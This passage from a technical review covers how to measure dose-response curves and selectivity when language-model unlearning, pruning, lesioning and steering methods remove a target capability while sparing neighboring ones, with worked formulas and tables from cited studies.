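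The dot product can be large even for facts that seem separate. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports that an update to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the target fact.

### Why the ratio changes later

The small-step formula ignores curvature, the change in a gradient as the weights move. With $H_N$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the neighbor's loss, the next term is

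$$\Delta L_N \approx \varepsilon\,(g_T \cdot g_N) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, g_T^{\top} H_N\, g_T .$$

Let $g_T^{\top} H_N g_T$ be 40 in the same example, and suppose for simplicity that the target's loss has no curvature.

| Step size | Rise in target's loss | Rise in neighbor's loss | Neighbor's rise divided by target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
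| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

If the original model is near a minimum of the neighbor's loss, $g_N$ is close to zero and the second term accounts for nearly all the damage. Damage then grows with the square of the step size while removal grows in proportion to it, so a small step looks far more selective than a large one.

The gradients also change direction and size over many steps. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, tracked the two dot products as they unlearned 5% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B. During about 60 steps of gradient ascent, the product for the target went from near zero to a magnitude of about 350,000. The product for the other data changed in the same way and by a similar amount. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40, and later steps did much less.

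The surge comes from the logarithm in the loss. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so as the probability of a token falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the multiplier rises from 2 to 1,000. Tokens that the model has already unlearned then dominate the update. With plain gradient ascent, the thirtieth step can be a far larger dose than the fifth, even at the same learning rate. Wang and colleagues weakened this effect by weighting each token by a power of its own probability, and the damage to other data became much smaller than the effect on the target.

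The optimizer also changes the dose. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, divides each weight's update by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes. This limits the surge, because the steps stay roughly as large as the learning rate however large the gradient gets. But it also changes the direction of the step. On the first step, for example, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, up or down according to the sign of that weight's gradient.

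Consider a model with two weights, where the gradient of the target's loss is $g_T = (3,\ 0.1)$ and the gradient of the neighbor's loss is $g_N = (0,\ 1)$. Plain gradient ascent barely moves the second weight, so the neighbor's loss rises 1% as much as the target's. On its first step, Adam moves both weights equally, so the neighbor's loss rises 32% as much. Neither ratio depends on the step size on that first step. Changing the optimizer can therefore change selectivity even if the method, data and learning rate stay the same.

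Adam also makes the weight on the forget loss useless as a dose in pure gradient ascent. Multiplying the loss by ten has almost no effect, because Adam divides the factor out. The weight matters only relative to that of another loss in the same objective.

Sondej and Yang rescale every unlearning update to a fixed length, which they describe as effectively the unlearning rate. This removes the variation in step size and makes steps within a run more comparable. The total distance from the starting weights still may not grow in proportion to the number of steps, because later updates can partly reverse earlier ones.

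### The retain loss is a second dose

Most methods also train on a retain set, which adds another gradient, $g_R$. With weight $\gamma$ on the forget loss and $\alpha$ on the retain loss, one small step of gradient difference gives

$$\Delta L_T \approx \varepsilon\,(\gamma \lVert g_T\rVert^2 - \alpha\, g_T \cdot g_R), \qquad \Delta L_N \approx \varepsilon\,(\gamma\, g_T \cdot g_N - \alpha\, g_R \cdot g_N).$$

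Dividing one by the other still cancels the step size, but it does not cancel $\gamma/\alpha$. Training applies two doses at once, one that removes and one that repairs, and a single number cannot describe both.

The second dose also varies during the run. The original model already does well on the retain set, so $g_R$ is usually small at first and grows as damage builds up. The same $\alpha$ may have little effect in the first few steps and a large effect later.

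This repair can also restore the target capability. Sondej and Yang ran Circuit Breakers, an existing method that pushes a model's internal activations on hazardous text away from their original values while preserving those on harmless text. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell, then abruptly rose again with further steps because the retain loss undid earlier removal. A capability that behaves this way can cross its half-loss point twice.

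Damage to other abilities can reverse in the same way. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) compared several methods on TOFU. With gradient difference and RMU, performance on retained material did not fall steadily during training and sometimes recovered late, so they extended their search from 2–10 passes through the data to 10–30. A team that stopped after five passes would have reported damage that further training repairs.

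The balance between the two losses can act more like a switch than a dial. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, analyzed a model that starts at a minimum where every training example has zero gradient, so that curvature alone drives the updates. Each step puts a weight $a$ on ascent and $1-a$ on descent. For a single model weight and no random variation between batches, their update reduces to

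$$w_{k+1} = \big[\,1 - \eta\,\big((1-a)\,h_R - a\,h_F\big)\big]\,w_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is the distance from the original value after $k$ steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $h_R$ and $h_F$ are the curvatures of the retain and forget losses.

Suppose $h_R = 3$, $h_F = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$. With $a = 0.5$, the model's distance from its starting point shrinks by 10% per step, so extra steps undo the removal instead of adding to it. With $a = 0.8$, the distance grows by 2% per step and is about seven times as large after 100 steps. The distance switches from shrinking to growing at $a = 0.75$.

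Chang and Khanna find that the two pushes cancel most when the retain and forget examples have similar curvature directions. They assume zero gradients, which is more realistic for a small network that fits its training data perfectly than for a large language model. A possible threshold is still a good reason to test several loss weights, because results at two weights may not predict the results between them.

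The cleanest way to draw a dose-response curve is to fix $\gamma/\alpha$, vary something else as the dose, and report $\gamma/\alpha$ with the curve. A second curve at a different $\gamma/\alpha$ would show how much of the selectivity comes from repair.

### Learning rate and number of steps

When steps are small, learning rate and number of steps are nearly interchangeable. A hundred steps at $10^{-5}$ move the weights about as far as fifty at $2\times10^{-5}$. The number of steps is much easier to vary, because a team can save the model at intervals during training and get a whole curve from one run, whereas each new learning rate needs its own run.

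Whether a higher learning rate always removes more depends on the method. *Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that trains a model to give the removed answer no more probability than a random word. On the news task of MUSE, raising this method's learning rate produced a smooth tradeoff between forgetting and retention, with no reversals. NPO and a related method called UnDIAL did not produce a smooth curve. The test covers few settings, but it shows that learning rate does not work as a steady dose for every method.

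The same learning rate is also a different dose in models of different sizes. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) searched for settings that worked on small GPT-2 models. Models with 20 and 50 million parameters did well at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ and a loss weight of 20, while those with 124 and 210 million needed a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$ and a loss weight of 25.

The number of steps has similar limits, even within one method. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people and then tried to remove some of those facts. On GPT-2 Small, NPO first met the criteria for successful removal after 280 steps with one random seed and 320 with another, and never met them with a third. A variant that trained only the last of the model's twelve blocks needed 480 steps, while one that trained the last three needed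 280.

Checkpoints must also be close enough together to show the change. In the experiments by Zehavi and colleagues, models trained with gradient difference collapsed during the first pass through the data, so those saved after each full pass had all collapsed. They had to save a checkpoint every 20 steps, about 40 in all, to see the transition.

### Do settings carry over to another dataset?

A setting can fail to transfer even when the method and the network stay the same. Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, tested this with Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which uses gradients but takes no training steps. SSD estimates how important each weight is to the forget set and to the full training set. It then shrinks each weight whose importance to the forget set is more than a chosen multiple of its importance to the full training set. This multiple is the threshold. A higher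 threshold changes fewer weights, so it is a smaller dose.

Muizz and colleagues removed one class at a time from image classifiers trained on three collections of small photographs. They scored each result by how far its accuracy was from a retrained model's, adding the gap on the retained classes to the gap on the removed class, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Best threshold | Weights changed | Distance when tuned | Distance with the setting tuned on the other two |
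|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 3.63% | 0.29 | 31.23 |
| CIFAR-20 | 15 | 0.60% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.23% | 0.51 | 32.42 |

Measuring the dose as the share of weights changed instead of the threshold doesn't help, because the best share varies sixteenfold. The useful range can also be very narrow. On CIFAR-10, increasing the threshold from 8 to 10 raised the distance from 0.29 to 93.49, about the same as for an unaltered model.

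SSD averages importance over batches of images, so the same threshold can have different effects at different batch sizes, even on one dataset. At a threshold of 8 on CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.29 with batches of 256 and 31.23 with batches of 64. When Muizz and colleagues used SSD's published default to remove the class "baby" from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the other classes was 72.8% with batches of 64 and 2.0% with batches of 512.

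Their own method, UnAct, ranks a network's units by how strongly they respond to the unwanted class and weakens a fixed share from the top of the ranking, over one or more rounds. A single setting stayed within 3.46 points of retraining on all three datasets. A share chosen by rank seems to transfer better than a threshold on a ratio, at least for these small classifiers. But the share isn't a universal unit of dose, since the best setting was twenty rounds on the top 1% of units for two of the datasets and one round on the top 10% for the third.

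### Scaling the finished change

Another approach is to train once and vary the strength afterward. If training changes the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, an experimenter can build the model

$$\theta(m) = \theta_0 + m\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

Setting $m = 0$ gives the original model and $m = 1$ gives the finished one. Every point on the curve comes from the same training run and lies in the same direction from the original model, so adding a point requires only another evaluation. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) uses values of $m$ between 0 and 1 and finds that the model's behavior changes smoothly.

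Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, show that the same multiplier covers several kinds of intervention. A layer of a network multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. The altered layer computes

$$(W + m\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m\,\Delta b).$$

Ordinary fine-tuning of a layer changes both $W$ and $b$. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters, changes only $W$, by adding the product of two small matrices to it. A steering vector changes only $b$.

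Xu and colleagues varied $m$ for all three in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and used pairs of opposite answers to measure preference and utility. Preference is the log odds that the model favors the answer with the intended trait over the one without it. Utility is the log odds that it gives either of these sensible answers rather than something else. Preference changed almost linearly at small multipliers, then leveled off. Utility was highest near $m = 0$, declined as the multiplier grew in either direction, and eventually leveled off.

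Similar shapes across three kinds of intervention are a good sign for dose-response curves, but the study concerns traits such as power-seeking rather than the removal of knowledge. Its utility score also does not test a neighboring capability. Xu and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula that nearly always explained more than 90% of the variation, but the formula for preference has nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit is only weak support for the theory behind it.

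The multiplier doesn't put different methods on a common scale. A value of 1 means the full weight change from the finished run, so a run twice as long would give a different change with the same label. The model at $m = 0.5$ may also differ from the model halfway through training, because the weights rarely move in a straight line during training. A curve from scaled weights and a curve from saved checkpoints can therefore have different selectivity ratios, even when both end at the same model.

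### Distance and KL divergence

Distance in weight space seems more objective, because it measures the change itself. The usual measure is the square root of the summed squared changes in all the weights. Along a fixed direction, this distance is the multiplier times a constant, so both give the same selectivity ratio.

Two methods can move the weights the same distance and have very different effects on the model's predictions, because some directions in weight space hardly affect the predictions while others change them drastically. Distance also depends on model size. If every weight moves by the same amount, a model with four times as many weights moves twice as far. A retain loss can also move the weights without removing anything, so more distance does not guarantee more removal.

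KL divergence measures the change in predictions instead. For an original distribution $p_0$ over possible next words and an altered distribution $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p_0(y)\,\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p(y)} .$$

The divergence between the distributions is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Researchers average it over many positions in a text, and the result does not depend on how many weights the model has.

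For small changes, KL divergence and distance have a simple relation. Let the weights move a distance $d$ in a fixed direction $u$. At $d = 0$ the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so its slope there is also zero. The first term that matters is therefore the squared one:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^2\,u^{\top} F\, u ,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the weights.

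Suppose $u^{\top} F u = 0.016$, and a model loses half of the target capability at a distance of 0.5 and half of a neighboring capability at a distance of 5. The KL divergences are 0.002 and 0.2, so a selectivity ratio of 10 in distance becomes 100 in KL divergence, even though the tradeoff curve is the same. At larger distances, KL divergence is no longer proportional to squared distance, and there is no simple conversion.

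The formula also shows why distance is a poor measure for comparing methods. If one method moves in a direction where $u^{\top} F u$ is 0.4 and another moves in a direction where it is 0.004, their divergences at a distance of 1 are 0.2 and 0.002.

KL divergence on neutral text, such as encyclopedia articles, allows a fair comparison of how much two methods disturb ordinary behavior. But it partly measures collateral damage, so a graph of removal against it is closer to a tradeoff curve than to a dose-response curve. It can also fail to detect the intervention, because a method that changes the model's behavior only on hazardous text could remove the whole target capability with a divergence near zero.

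Whether KL divergence predicts damage is still in dispute, and the evidence comes from teaching models new tasks, not from removing old capabilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and measured how far each trained model diverged from the original on the new task. In an experiment with handwritten digits, forgetting followed the same curve against KL divergence for both methods. A model trained on the outputs of a model that had undergone reinforcement learning also showed the same tradeoff between learning and forgetting. This suggests that what the model learned matters more than the algorithm.

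Later papers found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and the loss of other abilities across its models, methods and datasets. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive after training on one dataset, but often negative for instruction following after training on a biomedical dataset. Each correlation in that paper rests on only six models, so the negative ones may be noise. Even so, KL divergence looks like only a rough guide to damage, and neighboring abilities still need to be tested directly.

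### Compute as a dose

Processing time is a poor measure of dose, because a long run at a tiny learning rate can use a lot of compute without removing any of the target capability. It does have the same units for every method, and it matters to whoever pays for the compute.

The running time also depends on which stages the team counts. In a test on a larger image model, Muizz and colleagues removed a class in 73 seconds with UnAct and 1,373 seconds with SSD. SSD spent 1,248 of those seconds measuring how important each weight was to the training data, which a developer can do once and store for later requests. UnAct was 19 times faster with that stage included and 1.7 times faster without it.

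### Finding the useful range of strengths

Whatever the unit, most of the change often happens in a small part of the dose range. Zehavi and colleagues search for that part on a logarithmic scale. They test one strength that barely affects the model and one that badly damages it, then repeatedly pick two adjacent strengths and test their geometric mean. They prioritize gaps where the model's average probability for the forgotten answers passes through the range from 0.70 to 0.05, and they stop when the budget runs out or no large gap remains.

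In an invented example, the probability is 0.90 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.01 at a strength of 100. The first midpoint on a log scale is 3.2, where the probability is 0.80, and the next is 18, where it is 0.30. The largest remaining gap in the useful range is between 3.2 and 18, so the fifth test is at 7.5. Five evenly spaced strengths from 0.1 to 100 would have put four tests at 25 or higher, after most of the change.

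The same approach can locate a half-loss strength. If the two starting strengths differ by a factor of 1,000, testing four midpoints narrows the range to a factor of 1.5, and a fifth narrows it to 1.2. A selectivity ratio requires a separate search for the neighbor, whose half-loss strength may be far outside the range that matters for the target. The search also assumes that capability loss keeps rising with strength. If a retain loss brings the capability back, the search will find one crossing of the half-loss level and may miss another.

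Searching this way takes little compute when the dose is a multiplier, as it is for the steering-like method that Zehavi and colleagues propose. Gradient difference and RMU had no such multiplier in their experiments, so the researchers used saved checkpoints as the dose. Because the search gave different strengths for each random seed, they averaged the five curves at equal levels of forgetting, not at equal strengths.

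### What should a comparison hold constant?

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (Sondej, Yang and Windys, 2025), a progress report on a method called MUDMAN, prompted a disagreement about this on the AI safety forum where it was posted. One of its plots compared two techniques with the same amount of training on retained data, and the loss on that data rose sharply with one of them. A commenter objected that such a model was too damaged to be useful, and that better settings should have kept the loss almost level.

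Sondej agreed that a lower learning rate on the forget set would have reduced the damage, but said training would then take much longer. The plot could instead support the claim that one technique is more efficient, reaching the same removal within the same damage limit with less compute. Sondej was unsure whether to hold compute, disruption or removal constant. When developing new techniques, Sondej had found it most useful to leave out retain training, stop at a small amount of disruption and see which technique had removed the most.

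The choice can decide what a reader concludes, as with two invented methods, G and H.

| Held constant | Method G | Method H |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: 1 hour | 90% removed, 6% damage | 60% removed, 1% damage |
| Damage: 1% | 50% removed | 60% removed |
| Removal: 90% | 6% damage after 1 hour | 4% damage after 5 hours |

At equal compute, neither method is clearly better. H is more selective in the other two comparisons, but 90% removal takes five times as much training.

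Holding disruption constant means setting a limit on damage. Leaving out the retain loss, as Sondej prefers, removes the second dose, so the result reflects how selective the removal is before any repair. It is hard to find one limit that works for every method. Sondej and Yang stopped their later method when its loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, none of the older methods lowered accuracy on the target by more than one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang allowed those methods a 3% rise. This favored the older methods, but it meant disruption was no longer constant.

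Another way to equalize damage is to scale the finished change. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* adjusts the multiplier for each method until all the models perform equally well on other data, then compares how much of the target each has lost. This needs no retraining, but it evaluates each method using a weakened version of one finished run, which may be worse than a run tuned for that level of damage.

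Kaleem set limits on both removal and damage. A model had to answer at most 15% of the forgotten questions correctly, keep at least 80% of its accuracy on retained facts, and have perplexity at most 1.2 times the original model's. Kaleem used the earliest checkpoint that met all three conditions. For the larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, Kaleem tried learning rates in a fixed order and kept the first that worked.

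Gradient difference failed to qualify on either model, and RMU failed on GPT-2 in all three configurations. On Qwen3, RMU qualified only after Kaleem extended its training from 600 to 1,500 steps, and then barely, with 14.9% accuracy and a perplexity ratio of 1.195. Its inclusion in the comparison therefore depended on the compute budget. Qualifying models can still differ considerably. One NPO model met the same conditions with a perplexity ratio of only 1.06.

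The most direct way to compare collateral damage is to match methods on how much of the target capability they remove. The comparison should also include compute, particularly for methods with a retain loss, because a longer run may have repaired damage that a shorter one would have left.

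## What do measured dose-response curves look like?

To compare methods at the same level of removal, researchers need results for each method at several strengths. The clearest published examples come from pruning and steering, where adding a point to the curve requires no new training. For gradient methods, the closest substitute is usually the list of learning rates a team tried while tuning.

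### Pruning in small steps

Pochinkov and Schoots measured some of the earlier curves in 2024. They pruned the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers, 2% at a time for 50 steps, and after each step measured how often the model correctly predicted the next word in computer code (the target) and in general text. In an OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy on code had dropped by about 35% when accuracy on general text had dropped by 5%, and by about 80% when the drop on general text reached 20%. Both accuracies fell fairly smoothly from step to step.

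Those two points allow a check of the Hill equation. If the two curves had equal Hill slopes, the target's odds (fraction lost divided by fraction kept) would be a fixed multiple of the neighbor's. The multiple is about 10 at the first point and 16 at the second, so the curve for general text may be somewhat shallower than the curve for code. The check is approximate, partly because a model with no coding ability would still guess some of the words in a program, so the true floor is above zero.

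In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) give exact scores at seven pruning levels for Qwen2.5 models that specialize in mathematics or programming. They removed neurons starting with those least specific to the model's specialty, so the specialty is the capability that should survive.

| Neurons removed | Math, 7B | Math, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
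| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 79.3% | 45.1% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| 25% | 82.9% | 63.0% | 59.8% | 22.0% |
| 30% | 68.7% | 47.4% | 51.2% | 19.5% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% |

The small math model lost half of its original score between 30% and 35% pruning, and the small coding model between 20% and 25%. The two larger models still had just over half or more of their scores at 35%, so the experiment shows only that halving their scores takes more than 35% pruning. Siam and colleagues describe a threshold at 15–20% pruning, beyond which accuracy falls much faster. However, the decline in their scores seems to steepen gradually, and at different pruning levels for different models. The larger math model, for example, had its biggest drop between 25% and 30%.

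They also pruned in the opposite order, starting with the neurons most specific to the specialty, as a developer would to remove it. The models were close to failure at about 5% pruning and lost the specialty completely near 10%, while their answers to dialogue and reading questions changed much less. Pruning levels 5 percentage points apart work well for the first experiment but are too coarse for the second, because almost the whole transition happens before the second level.

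### What does random damage of the same size control for?

A capability may fail because researchers damaged the parts of the model that support it, or because they damaged a lot of the model. To separate these explanations, researchers can damage the same number of randomly chosen parts. Siam and colleagues did this with two random selections. At every pruning level, the models kept more of their specialty when the researchers chose neurons by activity than at random.

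Two other studies borrow their design from neurology, where doctors learn what a brain region does by examining patients with lesions (damage) there. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tried to imitate two forms of aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with poor grammar, while those with Wernicke's speak fluently but make little sense.

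Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, OLMoE and OLMo, on transcripts of patients with each condition and ranked the models' components by their contribution to that training. They then replaced the weights of the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of components in the original models with random numbers. OLMoE has 16 layers, each with 64 separate blocks called experts, so these lesions covered about 5 to 20 experts. OLMo has no experts, and its lesions covered groups of neurons.

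Larger lesions led to lower scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test. Targeted lesions did more damage than random lesions of the same size, especially at 2%. In OLMoE, the score fell faster with Wernicke lesions than with Broca lesions, but in OLMo the two curves converged.

This is good evidence that the damage was graded and that its location mattered, but weaker evidence of anything like human aphasia. The undamaged models scored between 94.0 and 94.8 out of 100, barely above the clinical cutoff of 93.8, so even a tiny decline would count as aphasia. The score also combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so its curve cannot show which ability failed first.

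Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, measured 21 separate symptoms instead. They lesioned five models with about a billion parameters each by setting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Damage to feed-forward layers led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while damage to attention layers, which move information between words, led to more problems with fluency and word forms. The distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points across all the lesions and 8.1 points when the whole matrix was set to zero.

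Some of the lesioned models resembled certain types of aphasia more than others, but their symptoms differed greatly from patients' in both number and mix. A falling score on a clinical test can hide that difference.

Roll and colleagues also found that the same lesion can have a very different effect in a larger model. In a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing a whole matrix in one layer caused no detectable symptoms, so they had to damage several layers at once. Zeroing 25% of one type of feed-forward matrix then produced repetitive loops in 41% of outputs, while damage to one type of attention matrix produced them in 2%.

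A random control with the same number of components may disturb the model less than the targeted lesion does, because a random selection can include many neurons that are rarely active. The control also tests only whether the choice of components matters. A targeted lesion could do far more damage than a random one and still destroy neighboring capabilities along with the target, so researchers need to test those capabilities too.

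### Steering one model in two settings

The most careful curve analysis comes from Pinto, who steered models with the same vector in ordinary chat and as agents using tools over several turns. Pinto compared one behavior across two settings rather than a target capability with a neighboring one, but the statistical problem is the same because both comparisons involve two responses to one dose.

Pinto studied eight cases across six models. In each case, the vector made a behavior either more or less common. Pinto tested the vector at a series of strengths, with 200 prompts per setting, and fitted each set of results with a four-parameter S-shaped curve like the Hill equation.

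In an earlier paper, Pinto divided the steering effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat at a single strength, and called a model an amplifier if the ratio was above 1 and an attenuator if it was below 1. The full curves show that these labels are unstable. The table covers the six cases that passed Pinto's checks, and Pinto calculated the ratio of effects for five of them.

| Model and intended change | Midpoint, chat | Midpoint, agent | Agent midpoint divided by chat | Ratio of effects, lowest to highest |
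|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo 2 7B, less | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, less | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, more | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B, more | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | – |

Every range in the last column includes 1, so neither label fits any of the five cases. The most extreme value, 10.05, comes from a case whose midpoints differ by a factor of only 1.6. At low strengths both effects are small, and a modest horizontal shift between steep curves can make one many times larger than the other. With Hill curves, a slope of about 5 would turn a 1.6-fold shift into a tenfold ratio of effects. At high strengths both curves level off, and the ratio depends on their final levels instead.

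The ratio can also be nearly the same for opposite shifts. Llama needs more steering as an agent than in chat, and Qwen2.5 7B needs less, yet the ratio of effects was 1.00 for Llama at a strength of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen at a strength of 53. A reader with only those two ratios would think the agent setting hardly mattered in either model. This kind of coincidence is not typical, since Pinto compared 80 pairs of results with opposite shifts and found overlapping uncertainty ranges in nine.

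Averaging over strengths doesn't solve the problem. For Llama, the ratio of the areas under the two curves was 0.97, which classifies the model as an attenuator, but the ratio at the highest strength was 1.11, which classifies it as an amplifier. Both numbers come from the same outputs, and both differ from 1 by more than the estimated uncertainty.

#### Enough strengths in the right place

Even Pinto's rule of at least five strengths over a fourfold range that includes the midpoint can be too weak, because it doesn't require several strengths inside the transition, which matter most. In one set of older results, Llama 3.1 8B was steered to make the behavior less common, and the response rate was 72% at a strength of 4 and zero at 8, 12, 16 and 32. The chat data met the rule, and the agent data were one strength short. A fifth agent strength above 8 would have met the rule without adding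 information about the midpoint, because the whole transition happened between 4 and 8.

#### Random vectors as a ceiling

Pinto also steered each model with at least five random vectors of the same length as the real one, using the same prompts and strengths. Very strong steering can overwhelm the prompt, making chat and agent results alike whatever the vector. To find where this happens, Pinto measured the gap between chat and agent results with the real vector and subtracted the median gap with the random vectors. This difference rises to a peak as the strength increases, and the ceiling is the first strength beyond the peak where the difference is zero or negative. A case counts only if both midpoints are below the ceiling.

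Two of the eight cases failed. In three of the six that passed, the steering never reached a ceiling at any strength tested, so those three passes are less informative.

The random vectors set this limit but do not enter the fitted curves. When Pinto subtracted their effects as a check, the conclusions stayed the same in five of the eight cases. The shift for OLMo 2 7B in the table grew from 5.5 to 8.3 units. In another check, Pinto fitted only the strengths below the ceiling, and Llama's shift rose from 1.0 to 1.4 units, but its uncertainty range extended just below zero. Llama is the only model in the table that clearly needs more steering as an agent, so the evidence that the shift can go in both directions is weaker than the main results suggest.

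#### A midpoint from collapsed outputs

One failed case was OLMo 2 7B when steered to make the behavior more common. Its fitted agent midpoint was at a strength of 37, where the outputs were already mostly incoherent. Only 23% were coherent at a strength of 30, and 1% at 43.

Pinto's analysis dropped incoherent outputs before fitting, which made this case worse. At a strength of 43, none of the 200 chat outputs was coherent, so the chat curve had no point there. Two of the 200 agent outputs were coherent, so the agent curve kept a point based on only those two. The software could not calculate an uncertainty for that point and used the smallest value it allowed. Because the fit gives more weight to points with less uncertainty, it weighted this point most heavily even though it was the least reliable.

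A team that removes a capability could easily make the same mistake by scoring only the answers a program can parse. It can avoid this by reporting the number of usable outputs at every strength and plotting coherence separately. Pinto did this too, and in nine of ten curves from the accepted cases, the midpoint was clearly below the strength at which the model lost half its coherence.

#### How much does the choice of curve matter?

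Pinto refitted five of the cases with five different S-shaped formulas. The original four-parameter curve fit best in only one case. The size of the shift between chat and agent varied by up to a factor of three depending on the formula, but its direction was the same in all 25 fits.

In all five cases, a sideways shift explained the difference between the two settings better than a vertical stretch did. This held in four of the five when Pinto left out strengths above the ceiling. In three cases, though, the sideways gap at 25% of the effect differed from the gap at 75%. This suggests that a selectivity ratio fitted to a target and a neighbor is better evidence of which capability is lost first than of how large the margin is.

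### Two learning-rate sweeps

Gradient methods rarely come with an analysis like Pinto's, but some papers list enough results for a reader to try one.

In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. They then used gradient ascent to remove its skill in three topics from the MATH benchmark: counting and probability, geometry, and number theory. The neighbors were other MATH topics and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They compared ordinary training of all the weights with their method, MAST, which trains 96 of the model's 112 attention matrices. Each run had 50 steps.

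| Weights trained | Learning rate | Target, correct of 150 | Other MATH topics, of 200 | GSM8K, of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| MAST | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 41 | 79 | 188 |
| MAST | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 37 | 76 | 190 |
| MAST | $7\times10^{-6}$ | 37 | 78 | 185 |
| MAST | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 28 | 71 | 182 |
| MAST | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 2 | 12 | 58 |
| All | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 42 | 80 | 184 |
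| All | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| All | $7\times10^{-6}$ | 0 | 7 | 13 |

The model writes out its answers, so guessing would score close to zero. Taking zero as the floor, half-loss is 22.5 correct answers on the target, 38.5 on the other MATH topics and 94 on GSM8K. Under MAST, the model falls past all three levels between strengths of $1\times10^{-5}$ and $1.5\times10^{-5}$. The selectivity ratio for either neighbor could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5, and the half-loss strengths alone don't show which capability reaches half-loss first.

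Interpolating the log odds gives ratios of about 1.3 for GSM8K and 1.2 for the other MATH topics. The same calculation for training all the weights gives 1.2 and 1.1. These ratios are so close that they are only weak evidence about which method is better.

Comparing collateral damage at the same level of target removal is more useful here, at least for moderate removal. At $1\times10^{-5}$, MAST removed 38% of the target, 3% of GSM8K and 8% of the other MATH topics. Linear interpolation suggests that training all the weights to remove the same share of the target would also remove about 7% of GSM8K and 18% of the other MATH topics, so MAST looks clearly more selective.

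The comparison at about 51% removal is uncertain because MAST has no measurement there. Training all the weights lowered performance by 9% on GSM8K and 27% on the other MATH topics. For MAST, interpolating the log odds gives losses of 6% and 14%, but linear interpolation gives 18% and 25%, so which method appears to do less damage to GSM8K depends on the interpolation. A MAST run at about $1.1\times10^{-5}$ would help settle this.

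The result also depends on what counts as the target. Zhou and colleagues set out to remove reasoning gained through reinforcement learning, but the model already answered 34 of the 150 target questions correctly before any of their training. If 34 is the floor, meaning the score that counts as complete removal, MAST reaches half-loss between $3\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$, and the ratio for both neighbors is between 2 and 5. After the worked examples but before reinforcement learning, the model answered 43. With 43 as the floor, even the weakest MAST setting removed everything that reinforcement learning had added. But reinforcement learning had added only two correct answers, which is less than the variation between training runs. Three MAST runs at $5\times10^{-6}$ left the model with 37, 37 and 41 correct answers.

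On a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, selectivity was worse. Training all the weights at $5\times10^{-6}$ removed 20% of the target and 38% of the other MATH topics. At $1\times10^{-5}$, MAST removed 41% of the target, 42% of the other MATH topics and 15% of GSM8K. MAST partly protected GSM8K's word problems, but it reduced the other MATH topics about as much as the target.

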